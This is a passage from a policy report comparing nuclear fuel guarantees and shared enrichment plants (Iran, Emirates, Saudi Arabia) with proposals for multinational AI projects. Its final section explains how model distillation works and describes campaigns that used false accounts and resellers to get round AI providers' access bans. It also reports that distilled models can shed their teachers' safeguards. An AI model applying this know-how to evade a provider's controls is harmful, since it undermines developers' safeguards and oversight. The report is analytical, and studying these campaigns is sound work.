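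This helped get the plan approved. Eight countries had voted against the Russian reserve in 2009, but nobody voted against the IAEA bank a year later. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa, which had opposed the reserve, abstained on the bank. American lobbying and changes in the board's membership also helped. India voted in favour partly because it hoped to become a supplier. In March 2011 the board approved the British guarantee by 26 votes to none, with eight abstentions, according to AFP's *UN atomic watchdog approves nuclear fuel assurance proposal* (2011).

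Harvey defends the lenient terms because the guarantee was meant to make the market dependable for countries that might otherwise build their own plants, and strict terms would have put those countries off. But without a promise in return, a country can accept the guarantee and enrich uranium anyway, so the guarantee works only on governments whose main worry is supply.

The eligibility rules cause a different problem. A country that quarrels with the suppliers over its nuclear programme will probably have a safeguards issue before the IAEA's board, which disqualifies it. John Ritch, then head of the World Nuclear Association, noted that nobody had explained how a law-abiding country would get fuel through the IAEA from the same governments that had refused to supply it. Harvey replies that the board has 35 members and could vote down a false accusation. This is a reasonable safeguard against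 one hostile supplier, but a weaker one against a group of suppliers with many allies on the board.

### Choices in the Emirates, Brazil and Saudi Arabia

The United Arab Emirates is the clearest case of a country that renounced enrichment. It announced the policy in 2008 and made it legally binding in its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States. The government reasoned that an enrichment plant would be uneconomic for the few reactors it planned and that building one would alarm other countries. In return, it got American cooperation for a programme based on South Korean reactors, whose design drew on American technology.

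Fuel guarantees had little to do with the Emirates' decision to renounce enrichment. The Emirates gave money to the IAEA bank and co-sponsored the resolution that created it, but announced its policy more than two years before the board approved the bank. It relied on the market for its supply, and in 2012 signed contracts with six companies, including Urenco, Areva and Russia's Tenex. Its agreement with the United States lets it ask for new terms if Washington gives another Middle Eastern country a better deal, so its renunciation depends partly on what its neighbours obtain.

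Brazil has large uranium deposits and has chosen to enrich some of its own reactor fuel, using centrifuges that its navy developed. The navy also wants a nuclear-powered submarine. No civilian fuel bank could supply fuel for it, because the IAEA's terms forbid any military use.

Brazil also has a real supply grievance. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission, whose plants were fully booked, told Brazil and other customers that it could no longer guarantee enrichment for some of the reactors they were planning. Brazil made its agreement with West Germany the following year. The modern guarantees would not have covered this shortage, because it was commercial and they mostly exclude commercial disruptions.

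Saudi Arabia wants to keep the option of enriching uranium. Its energy minister said in January 2025 that the kingdom would enrich its own uranium and sell it. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman gave a military reason for interest in nuclear technology in 2018, when he told American television that if Iran built a bomb, Saudi Arabia would follow as soon as possible. A fuel guarantee could weaken the commercial reason for enriching only by making imports cheaper, and it does not address the military one.

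In July 2026 the United States announced a civil nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia and stressed its safeguards, according to Al-Monitor's *US announces civilian nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026). If an American agreement allowed Saudi Arabia to enrich uranium, the United Arab Emirates would have grounds to reopen the terms of its own agreement with Washington.

Most countries with nuclear power buy their enriched uranium abroad, and did so long before the fuel bank existed. The guarantees were therefore aimed at a small group of countries, several of which had reasons other than supply for wanting their own plants.

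### What the statistics can show

Political scientists disagree about whether nuclear assistance makes countries more likely to seek weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found in 2009 that countries receiving peaceful help were more likely to start weapons programmes, particularly if they faced security threats. Matthew Kroenig found the same year that "sensitive" assistance, such as help with enrichment or reprocessing plants, increased the danger, but ordinary civil help did not.

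In 2017 Nicholas Miller found that countries with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. He suggested that such programmes make secret weapons work easier to detect and expose a country to costly sanctions.

Kroenig's result supports the policy of supplying fuel while withholding enrichment technology. Fuhrmann's suggests that this policy still has risks, because reactors and training can help a later weapons effort. All of these correlations are hard to interpret, because suppliers choose whom to help and countries that want weapons may seek out assistance. None of the three studies tests fuel guarantees, which came too late for Fuhrmann and Kroenig to study. The four guarantees also offer little to analyse, since countries do not have to join the IAEA bank in advance and none has drawn on it.

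### Shared plants offered to Iran

Iran received more offers of shared enrichment and guaranteed fuel than any other country. After Russia's proposal of November 2005, the main ones were these:

| Date | Offer | Where the enrichment would take place | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2006 | Six powers offer a share in a plant, plus a reserve of up to five years' fuel | Russia | Iran refuses to suspend its own enrichment first |
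| October 2009 | Fuel for a research reactor in Tehran, in exchange for 1,200 kg of Iranian LEU | Russia | The two sides disagree about the timing and place of the exchange |
| July 2015 | A nuclear deal with limits, inspections and relief from sanctions | Iran, up to 3.67% | Iran accepts, and the United States withdraws in 2018 |
| May and June 2025 | A regional consortium | In dispute | Israel and the United States attack Iran before any agreement |

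The one offer Iran accepted left centrifuges running on Iranian soil. In 2005 President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad had also invited foreign companies to join Iran's enrichment programme as partners, with the work staying in Iran. Both sides were therefore willing in principle to share a plant, but disagreed about which country it should be in.

The research-reactor offer of 2009, which was meant to reduce Iran's uranium stockpile, gave Iran a practical grievance. The reactor makes medical isotopes and needs uranium enriched to almost 20%. When the exchange fell through, Iran began enriching to that level itself, which brought its uranium much closer to weapons grade.

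In 2015 the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, suggested that Iran might one day offer some of its own uranium to the fuel bank, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Kazakhstan agree to create nuclear fuel bank*. That prospect ended when the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. Iran later exceeded the deal's limits and in 2021 began enriching uranium to 60%.

### The consortium of 2025

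American and Iranian negotiators discussed a regional consortium in the spring of 2025. Iran and Arab countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates would have shared a plant that produced reactor fuel under international inspection. The Gulf countries could have taken part in enrichment without building their own plants, and the United States would have gained partners with a strong interest in watching Iran.

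The negotiators disagreed about where a consortium should enrich uranium. The United States wanted enrichment done outside Iran, at least eventually. Press reports described an American draft that would have allowed some low-level enrichment in Iran for a time, but President Trump then said the United States would allow none. Iranian officials were open to a consortium inside Iran but rejected one that would replace Iran's own enrichment.

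Both governments had reasons to treat the plant's location as decisive. A plant in Iran would expose the partners to breakout, and the black-box terms used in New Mexico would not help much against a host with its own centrifuge industry. A plant elsewhere would leave Iran where it had been with Eurodif, owning shares in a plant that other governments controlled.

To get around this problem, Germany had proposed in 2007 that a host country hand a piece of territory to the IAEA, which would license the plant there and control its exports. The IAEA's board never approved the plan. It would have reduced the problem of location but not removed it, because the host country would still have surrounded the plant and could have seized it.

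Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, rejected the American proposal on 4 June 2025. He argued that a hundred nuclear power stations would be useless without enrichment, because Iran would have to ask the United States for fuel and accept its conditions. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, two days before the next round of talks was due. The United States bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June.

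### The war and the talks of 2026

Before those attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026). Inspectors could not verify how much survived or where it was. A new war began on 28 February 2026, with more air strikes on nuclear facilities.

The stockpile matters because it needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. On the same assumptions as the earlier calculations, turning 60% uranium into weapons-grade material takes about 5 SWU per kilogram of product, compared with 200 from natural uranium. Material for one bomb would take about 140 SWU, which about 140 of the most basic centrifuges could supply in a year. The whole stockpile could yield enough for about ten bombs with roughly 1,500 SWU. Producing material for a single bomb from ordinary reactor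 fuel takes more than that.

In June 2026 Gulf and European governments argued that Iran had no civilian justification for this uranium, as Massoud (2026), in *Gulf and European states raise concern over Iran's nuclear programme*, reports. For a few weeks that month a settlement looked close:

- On 17 June American officials read out wording under which Iran would dilute its enriched uranium, according to AFP's *US says Iran agrees to dilute uranium under peace deal* (2026). The two countries still had to agree how to do it.
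- On 22 June, after talks in Switzerland, Vice President JD Vance announced that Iran would let IAEA inspectors return. The Straits Times' *Vance hails ‘good foundation’ for Iran deal after direct talks* (2026) quoted Vance's description of a "very good foundation" for a final deal.

Dilution would have been a substantial concession, because uranium at 5% would need about eleven times as much further enrichment work for each bomb. Iran would still have kept the material at home, which it cared about more than the enrichment level.

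The settlement did not hold. In October Vance was still asking for a "meaningful" cut in Iran's enrichment capacity as a condition for ending the war, according to *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026). *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (Al-Monitor, 2026) noted that it was unclear whether this replaced the American demand for zero enrichment or was only a first step towards it.

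Iran's position on the stockpile was firmer. On 11 November Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of its Supreme National Security Council, said that Iran would not remove "a single atom" of enriched material and had told Russia so. He said Iran planned to use the uranium in nuclear-powered ships and submarines, according to the Russian magazine Profile (2026). This is a known use for highly enriched uranium, as Britain's plans show, but Iran has no such vessels.

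The American position was less clear. The Israeli news site Walla (2026) cited an Al Arabiya report that Washington was ready to allow enrichment on Iranian soil under a proposal from Pakistan and Qatar. In November Rezaei denied that any talks were taking place. By 21 November negotiations had stalled over the stockpile, according to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026). At the end of the month Rezaei told CNN that Iran had not answered a letter from Vance because Trump had broken their agreement, according to the Russian state broadcaster RT (2026). Large-scale fighting had mostly stopped by then, but in December Trump cast doubt on the talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026).

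### Whether Iran ever wanted the fuel

One explanation for Iran's refusals is that fuel was never its main concern. Iran has one nuclear power station, at Bushehr, and Russia supplies the fuel. An enrichment plant makes no economic sense for a single reactor. A government that only wanted electricity would also have had little reason to build its first centrifuge plant in secret, as Iran did, or to later produce a large quantity of uranium at an enrichment level that no power station uses.

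The other explanation is that Iran wanted dependable fuel but could not trust those offering it. It had already lost the dispute over Eurodif. The United States left a deal after the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was complying with it. Israel attacked Iran during negotiations, and the United States joined in. When the Russian reserve opened, Iran did not qualify because it had safeguards disputes before the IAEA's board. Its envoy dismissed the IAEA bank as "a new problem", according to the Deccan Herald.

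Iran's record fits the first explanation better. It turned down offers that would have improved its fuel supply but moved enrichment abroad, and it accepted the 2015 deal, which did little for its fuel supply but let it keep its centrifuges. This suggests that Iran valued having its own plant more than a secure fuel supply, whether for status, bargaining power or the option of building a bomb.

Distrust still explains part of this, because a government that expects an attack from the suppliers may both want a weapons option and distrust their fuel. Better fuel terms would not remove that fear. Iran's distrust did not rule out every agreement, though. The 2015 deal shows that it would accept strict limits if it kept some enrichment.

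The most credible guarantee would have been several years' worth of fuel stored inside Iran. The 2006 offer included a fuel reserve but did not promise to keep it in the country. Storing fuel this way is fairly safe only in a country that cannot enrich uranium, and by 2006 Iran could. The suppliers could have offered such a store at much lower risk before Iran had working centrifuges. A country offering AI access in return for restraint would likewise do better to make the offer early.

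## AI proposals that borrow from shared enrichment

Since 2023, researchers have proposed several international projects to build advanced AI and share it among member countries. One researcher, Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University, compares such a project to an enrichment plant. No prominent proposal appears to use Urenco as its model, but anyone designing such a project must still decide, as Urenco's founders and Eurodif's partners did, who owns the plant, who controls what leaves it, what members can use and how much they learn.

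### A central training site and its licensees

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States, allied governments and leading Western AI and chip companies train the most advanced models together. The members would share the cost of the chips and data centres, which would be in the United States and protected by its security services. Belfield expected that by 2030 a leading training run could need tens of millions of chips and hundreds of billions of dollars.

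Belfield considers unanimous decisions, majority voting and votes weighted by contribution, but doubts that the United States would accept any of them, because it could face deadlock or lose a vote. The US government would more likely make the decisions after informing or consulting its partners, who could bargain before joining and leave if unhappy. Belfield's closest precedent is the F-35 fighter, whose partner countries fall into three tiers that reflect how much each country pays, how much technology it receives and how early it gets the aircraft.

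The allies would have more bargaining power than Eurodif's foreign partners, who contributed little except money and orders. A Dutch company makes machines essential to chip factories, and Taiwan makes the most advanced chips. Belfield thinks the allies could threaten to start their own project, but calls this a second-best option, partly because the East Asian allies depend on the United States for defence.

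Members could use the finished model by sending requests to the central site, like customers of any hosted service. Alternatively, the project could send the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country, which would run the model, adapt it to local needs and offer access to it. Belfield likens this second option to a central enrichment plant that ships low-enriched uranium to power stations. An international AI agency would monitor the licensees, as the IAEA monitors reactor fuel. It would try to stop them from copying the model or making it dangerous through fine-tuning (training it a little further on new data).

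Licensed model weights would be harder to control after delivery than reactor fuel. A reactor uses up its fuel, so its owner has to keep buying more, but a licensee can run the same weights for years. Turning reactor fuel into bomb material also takes much more enrichment, and the customer has no centrifuges. Fine-tuning a model usually takes a tiny fraction of the computing used in its original training, and a licensee already needs suitable chips to run its service. The licensee is therefore like a country with both a stock of low-enriched uranium and a small centrifuge plant, and inspectors would have a harder job there than at a power station.

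Belfield also suggests selling the project's old chips to licensees when it moves to a new generation, which is a little like Urenco selling its used centrifuges to its customers. Belfield expects chips to go out of date within a few years, so the buyers would stay behind the leaders. Those buyers could still build weaker models, some of which might also be dangerous.

Another of Belfield's ideas is closer to Urenco's unanimity rule. Chip makers could design chips that start a large training run only after every party has approved it with a cryptographic signature. Each member could then veto large training runs in the others' countries, whereas the Treaty of Almelo gives the Netherlands no veto over a British military plant. But Belfield suggests this mainly to discourage chip smuggling, and expects the US government to keep the final say in the joint project.

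### One laboratory for the world

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single international laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means a system that can do most of the work people do.) Member countries would ban everyone else from training models with more than a set amount of computation, suggested as 10^24 operations, and would restrict chip exports to countries that refused to join. Belfield cites an estimate that training GPT-4, the leading model of the time, took about 20 times that many operations.

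Members would fund the laboratory together and share its benefits. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first benefits to be scientific discoveries, such as medical treatments, which the laboratory would check for safety before releasing. If it later built safe general-purpose systems, members would also share the income from them. Members would not get access to the laboratory's internal research. Hausenloy and colleagues want member countries to influence the direction of AI but don't specify voting rules.

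Their precedents include the physics laboratory CERN, the fusion project ITER and the Manhattan Project. The design also resembles the international monopoly in the Acheson-Lilienthal plan of 1946. It does more to guard against insiders than Urenco's treaty did. Scientists would work in separate groups, accept monitoring of their private lives and face prison for revealing secrets. They would also agree not to work on similar projects after they left. German centrifuge specialists did such work for Iraq after leaving their jobs. The agreement would offer little protection once a scientist had moved to a country that won't enforce it.

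The host country would also be a problem. France had no need to seize Eurodif's plant, but a country that seized the consortium's laboratory would gain the only one of its kind. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral, secure location in a country like Singapore, but a host might not stay neutral once it had something so valuable on its territory.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter approach, a treaty that would stop the most dangerous AI work entirely while keeping today's safe applications available.

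### Mid-sized countries building together

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) is the AI plan most like Urenco. It proposes that countries with AI researchers, data and some computing capacity, but not enough to compete alone, build advanced models together. In 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. The paper projects that the cost of the most expensive training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028. A model costs the same to train however many countries use it, so partners can save money by sharing one, as Urenco's founders did by sharing the cost of enrichment.

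Members would contribute money, computing capacity, data or staff. Their rights to license the models might be equal or in proportion to their contributions. They would regularly share research findings, and the founding agreement would cover jointly developed trade secrets, which matter because leading AI companies rely on secrecy more than on patents. The Treaty of Almelo dealt with the same issue through free licences and royalties.

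The Blueprint lets the founders decide whether to license the models, host them centrally or publish the weights. It proposes that governments supervise the project but give its managers enough freedom to avoid long searches for consensus. It doesn't propose requiring a unanimous vote on exports, so a member that distrusted a foreign customer might have less power than the Dutch government had over fuel for Brazil.

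Urenco's founders all had centrifuge programmes before they formed the company, but most of these countries have never trained a leading model. Abecassis and colleagues argue that the countries could attract the necessary people, counting 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. But the figure includes people who have moved to the United States, whom the partnership would have to persuade to leave.

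In *Access is Not Safety* (2026), Sophia Hatz, who also worked on the Blueprint, and Rafael Andersson Lipcsey renewed the case after an American order briefly cut Europe off from an advanced model in June 2026. They argue that members would gain a say in how developers train and test models, which no supply contract gives them. They accept that Europe has only about a tenth of America's AI computing capacity. Distributed training, in which data centres in different places work on the same model, would let European countries combine their capacity, but its newest methods have not yet produced a model as large as the leading ones.

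Others doubt that mid-sized countries can catch up. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that they can't match the United States or China at every stage, and shouldn't give up valuable partnerships by trying. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht says a country that wants real independence has to compete using methods already known to work, and dismisses anything less as "sovereignty theatre". Leicht's argument challenges the Blueprint, which relies partly on new research to make up for a smaller budget.

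Urenco's history partly supports the Blueprint here. Urenco's founders chose centrifuges instead of copying America's diffusion plants, which were huge and used a lot of electricity. But centrifuges already worked when the founders signed their treaty, and the new AI partnership would still have to find its cheaper method.

### Which kinds of sharing pass on capability

A country can also share AI without a joint project. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), distinguishes between sharing the resources for building AI, sharing access to finished systems, and sharing the money those systems earn. Claire Dennis also co-wrote the proposal for a single world laboratory.

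Sharing resources passes on the most capability. It can mean giving a country chips, data, trained engineers or information about how developers train their models. Dennis and colleagues point out that one of these without the others may achieve little, since chips are of limited use without people who can program them. A supplier can withdraw computing time it provides over the internet but can't easily take back chips it has shipped.

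Access through an app or a hosted service does not give customers the means to build a model, although they may learn something by distilling its outputs. Publishing the weights gives people more control, because anyone with enough chips can then run and modify the model. Price and poor internet connections can also limit how much people benefit from access. In January 2025, a standard ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month, more than a fifth of average income in a low-income country, and about a third of the world's people had no reliable internet connection.

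Sharing the profits from AI does not by itself give recipients the ability to build it. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of their profits if these became extraordinarily large. Recipients could spend the money on schools or hospitals, or on building AI if they could find someone to sell them the chips. Iran's stake in Eurodif ended up working in a similar way, as it apparently brought dividends but no fuel or technology.

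### The proposals on the IAEA's two scales

The IAEA's 2005 expert group rated partners by their access to technology and by their involvement in the project. By the first measure, a customer of a hosted AI service has no access. Running a model from its weights corresponds to operating centrifuges, and fine-tuning it corresponds roughly to maintaining them. A country that can train a successor to the model has full access.

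| Arrangement | What members receive | Access to technology | Involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urenco's founders | Fuel and centrifuge designs | Full | Joint research, design and construction |
| Eurodif's foreign partners | Fuel and dividends | None | Ownership, some part in management |
| Angarsk's foreign members | Priority for enrichment they pay for | None | Ownership, some part in management |
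| Belfield's project, hosted | Use of a central model | None | Shared funding, consultation |
| Belfield's project, licensed | A copy of the model | Operating and adapting | Shared funding, consultation, running the copy |
| Consortium (MAGIC) | Discoveries, later income | None | Shared funding; voting rules unsettled |
| Blueprint | Models, findings and trade secrets | Full | Joint research, design and construction |
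| GovAI: resources | Chips, data, training or know-how | Partial to full | Supply, or a shared pool of computing |
| GovAI: access | A service or published weights | None for a service; operating and adapting for weights | Supply only |
| GovAI: proceeds | Money or shares | None | None, or ownership of shares |

The AI entries are approximate because most of the plans leave important terms undecided. For example, if Belfield's project copied the F-35's tiers, its largest contributors would learn more than the others.

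Belfield's licensees have no equivalent among the three enrichment ventures. They would know how to run and adapt the product, as Urenco's founders do, but would have little more say over the central plant than Eurodif's partners had. A licensee could do a lot with its copy and still have no vote on whether it received the next one. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) raises a related concern that controls built into AI hardware could leave poorer countries with infrastructure they can use but can't govern. States without enrichment plants objected to fuel guarantees for much the same reason.

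### Why CERN and Intelsat come up more often

According to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, scholars designing an international AI project usually look to the Manhattan Project or CERN. Forethought prefers Intelsat, the international body that built and owned a global satellite network, because it thinks people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce. Its later proposal, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, also draws heavily on Intelsat.

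The commercial argument applies equally to Urenco, which sells its product at a profit. Urenco is also a better guide to keeping secrets. Belfield notes that CERN is mainly scientific, has no significant military use and can include rival countries, none of which would be true of an advanced AI project. One reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* responded that a multinational project might be unable to stop its technology from spreading. Urenco's founders wrote much of their treaty to deal with that problem, but Khan still got the designs out.

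### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

Many researchers think nuclear precedents are a poor guide to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) collects their objections. AI has uses throughout the economy, while a nuclear weapon has one narrow purpose. Software is hard to detect, and private companies do most AI development. Experts disagree about the risks, and the technology changes quickly and unpredictably. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* adds that AI has no ingredient that governments can withhold as they can enriched uranium or plutonium, though chips come closest.

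Defenders of the comparison reply that chips are similar enough for it to hold. According to Belfield, the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. The most advanced AI chips make up fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips, so inspectors could ignore almost all the others. Belfield expects a leading data centre in 2030 to use five gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power stations produce. A secret centrifuge plant would be far easier to hide because it needs so little power.

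This is a good answer to the objection that inspectors would have nothing to count, as long as the aim is to find very large training runs. It works less well for finished models, which need much less computing to run. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Belfield co-wrote, argues for controlling chips but, as Hatz reports, also notes that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material. It adds that publishing a model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

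Two objections remain even though chips are scarce: AI has uses throughout the economy, and private companies build most of it. The United Arab Emirates lost little by giving up enrichment, but a country that gave up building AI might come to depend on others in many industries and in its armed forces, so it would probably want much more in return. Private ownership also makes a joint project harder to start. Urenco's founding governments could promise to obtain licences for the technology because they or their national bodies largely held it. Belfield estimates that nationalising the leading American AI companies at market prices would cost trillions of dollars, so wants them to join as partners who can make a profit.

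Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many don't depend on the two technologies being very similar. Some borrow concepts, such as deterrence, to describe competition between states. Others use nuclear failures as warnings, or cite the bold plans of 1946 to show that governments have seriously considered such ideas before. A nuclear policy that wouldn't work for AI can also be instructive if it's clear why.

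This is a fair defence of studying the history, but the review can't show how useful the comparison is overall. Hatz included only works that drew on nuclear history in some depth and made recommendations for AI, so the sample favours authors who already found the comparison helpful. It also takes less evidence to justify borrowing a concept than borrowing an institution. Belfield's proposal to ship model weights like reactor fuel depends on weights behaving like fuel after delivery, but the two differ in important ways.

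The case for controlling chips also depends on how developers train their models. Belfield concedes that the plan would be much less attractive if better algorithms reduced the need for computing power or if distributed training improved. In a 2022 experiment that Belfield cites, a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train when the work was spread out. Distributed training methods have improved since, and Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey rely on them in their case for a partnership. If these methods work for the largest models, mid-sized countries in Europe and elsewhere could build such a model without a giant data centre, but inspectors would find it harder to spot a government secretly doing the same.

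## Whether AI outputs pass on capability

A country that uses a hosted AI service gets only the model's answers, but developers can use those answers to train another model. This practice, called distillation, is the main reason to doubt that a supplier can let other countries use advanced AI without also giving them some of the ability to make it.

### How a student learns from a teacher

In distillation, a developer asks a strong model (the teacher) many questions and trains a weaker model (the student) to reproduce the teacher's answers. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

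A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, then picks one. If the developer has only the teacher's answers, it trains the student to consider those answers likely. For a question x and an answer made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the training reduces this loss:

L(answers) = − Σₜ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

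Here p is the probability the student gives to the token the teacher wrote, given everything before it. The loss would be zero if p were 1 for every token.

A developer who can also see the teacher's probabilities, q, can train the student to match all of them at each step:

L(probabilities) = Σₜ Σᵥ q(v) ln( q(v) / p(v) )

The inner sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and the loss is zero when the two models agree completely. Suppose the teacher gives "safe" a probability of 70%, "effective" 25% and everything else 5%, while the student gives them 50%, 40% and 10%. If the teacher writes "safe", the answer contains only that word, but the probabilities also show that "effective" was a reasonable second choice. The loss, about 0.08 here, measures the student's error across all the options.

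Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that hosted services usually allow only the first method because they return text without the probabilities. (Interconnects is the newsletter of Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has trained open models.) Hiding the probabilities makes copying slower and more expensive, but not impossible. If a customer queries the teacher often enough, its outputs will appear in proportion to their probabilities, and the average of the first loss will differ from the second only by a constant. A country that held the weights, like the licensees in Belfield's plan, could calculate the probabilities itself.

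### From copying style to copying skill

In 2023, researchers at Stanford spent less than $600 on Alpaca, a small open model that they trained on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. Many similar imitations followed, and Arnav Gudibande and colleagues tested such models. Human judges rated about 70% of the imitations' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But the imitations had picked up ChatGPT's style rather than its knowledge, and their results on tests of knowledge and programming had improved little or not at all unless the training examples closely covered the task.

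The results of 2025 were quite different. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained several smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, mostly worked solutions from its reasoning model R1. One of them, with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), solved 72.6% of the problems in a hard American mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same starting model by trial and error, it solved 47%.

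The s1 project, by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, trained a model on only 1,000 questions with worked solutions from a Google model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The model solved 8 of 30 competition problems before training and 15 afterwards, or 17 when the researchers extended its reasoning.

The student models of 2025 started from much better models than Alpaca did, and they trained on worked solutions as well as answers. A thousand examples are too few to teach much mathematics, so training probably drew out ability that s1 already had. Another experiment from 2025 supports this: student models lost only about 3% of their performance when the worked solutions contained mistakes, provided the steps still followed a sensible order. Distillation therefore helps most when a developer already has a capable model, which is a low barrier because anyone can download one.

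### What students gain, and what they miss

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has compared a student model trained on another model's full reasoning with one trained on summaries of it. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software faults, the student trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% and the one trained on summaries scored 71.8%, according to 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. Opus 4.8 itself scores 88.6%, according to jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki. The student trained on summaries was therefore about 17 points behind its teacher, and the other about 8. These scores don't show how much either student improved, because they don't include its score before training.

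Some skills transfer much better than others. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* expresses a student's progress as a share of the distance it had to cover:

progress = (student after − student before) / (teacher − student before)

*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) reports that a student model with under a billion parameters, learning to summarise text, made 92% progress on the length of its summaries but only 12% on their faithfulness to the original. As in 2023, the student learned form more easily than content.

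A narrow skill can be very cheap to copy. *StepGap* (2026) describes a student model trained on a teacher model's outputs to find missing evidence in a chain of reasoning. The student reached 87% of the teacher's score after two hours of training on one chip, using teacher outputs that cost $8.

The student's size also matters. In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student with 0.6 billion parameters could learn little from a far larger model, but one with 1.7 billion could learn from a teacher with 8 billion. Across the 12 sizes of tiny model tested in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), the gap between student and teacher shrank as the student grew.

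A stronger teacher model does not always produce a better student. *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation* (2026) cites work by Lu and Liu in which strengthening the teacher eventually stopped helping the student or even reversed its gains. This effect may be small in practice. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) concludes that a much stronger teacher is usually still worth having, although distillation made students worse on some tasks.

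Most of these experiments used small student models. The limits seen in the experiments would matter to a country with few chips, but much less to a large company whose own model is already nearly as capable as the teacher.

Large companies face a different limit. According to Lambert, the best models now need a lot of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. Most of the computing goes into the student model's own attempts, which the teacher model's answers cannot replace. The teacher can still set the tasks and grade the results, and DeepSeek used Claude for grading.

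Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that a model distilled from another model's answers can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even if those answers hardly mention either subject. The original model's safeguards do not transfer. A supplier that refuses questions about weapons therefore cannot assume that its other answers are harmless as training material.

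### The campaigns of 2026

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of getting around this through resellers with large networks of false accounts. According to Anthropic, the three collected more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's reply) through about 24,000 accounts. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek for only about 150,000.

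By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic gave these figures for the campaigns it had traced since then:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | False accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at its peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure given |
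| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 over ten days |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

Moonshot and DeepSeek also secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's replies, and kept copies for training. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts from data vendors.

Other American AI companies have been targeted besides Anthropic. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting hidden reasoning from its models around the release of R1. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), three U.S. security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, named six Chinese companies and listed OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok among the models distilled. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies'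 AI development rather than a supplement to it.

That advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but both came out later that year. The mistake does not undermine the evidence that large campaigns took place, which also rests on Anthropic's records, but it is a reason to be cautious about the agencies' stronger claim that distillation was the core of these companies' work.

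Lambert was sceptical of that idea in February. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. He thought this could meaningfully improve a model. The main set of teaching examples for Olmo 3, an open American model he worked on, had 20 billion tokens. Even so, he did not consider distillation a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' progress.

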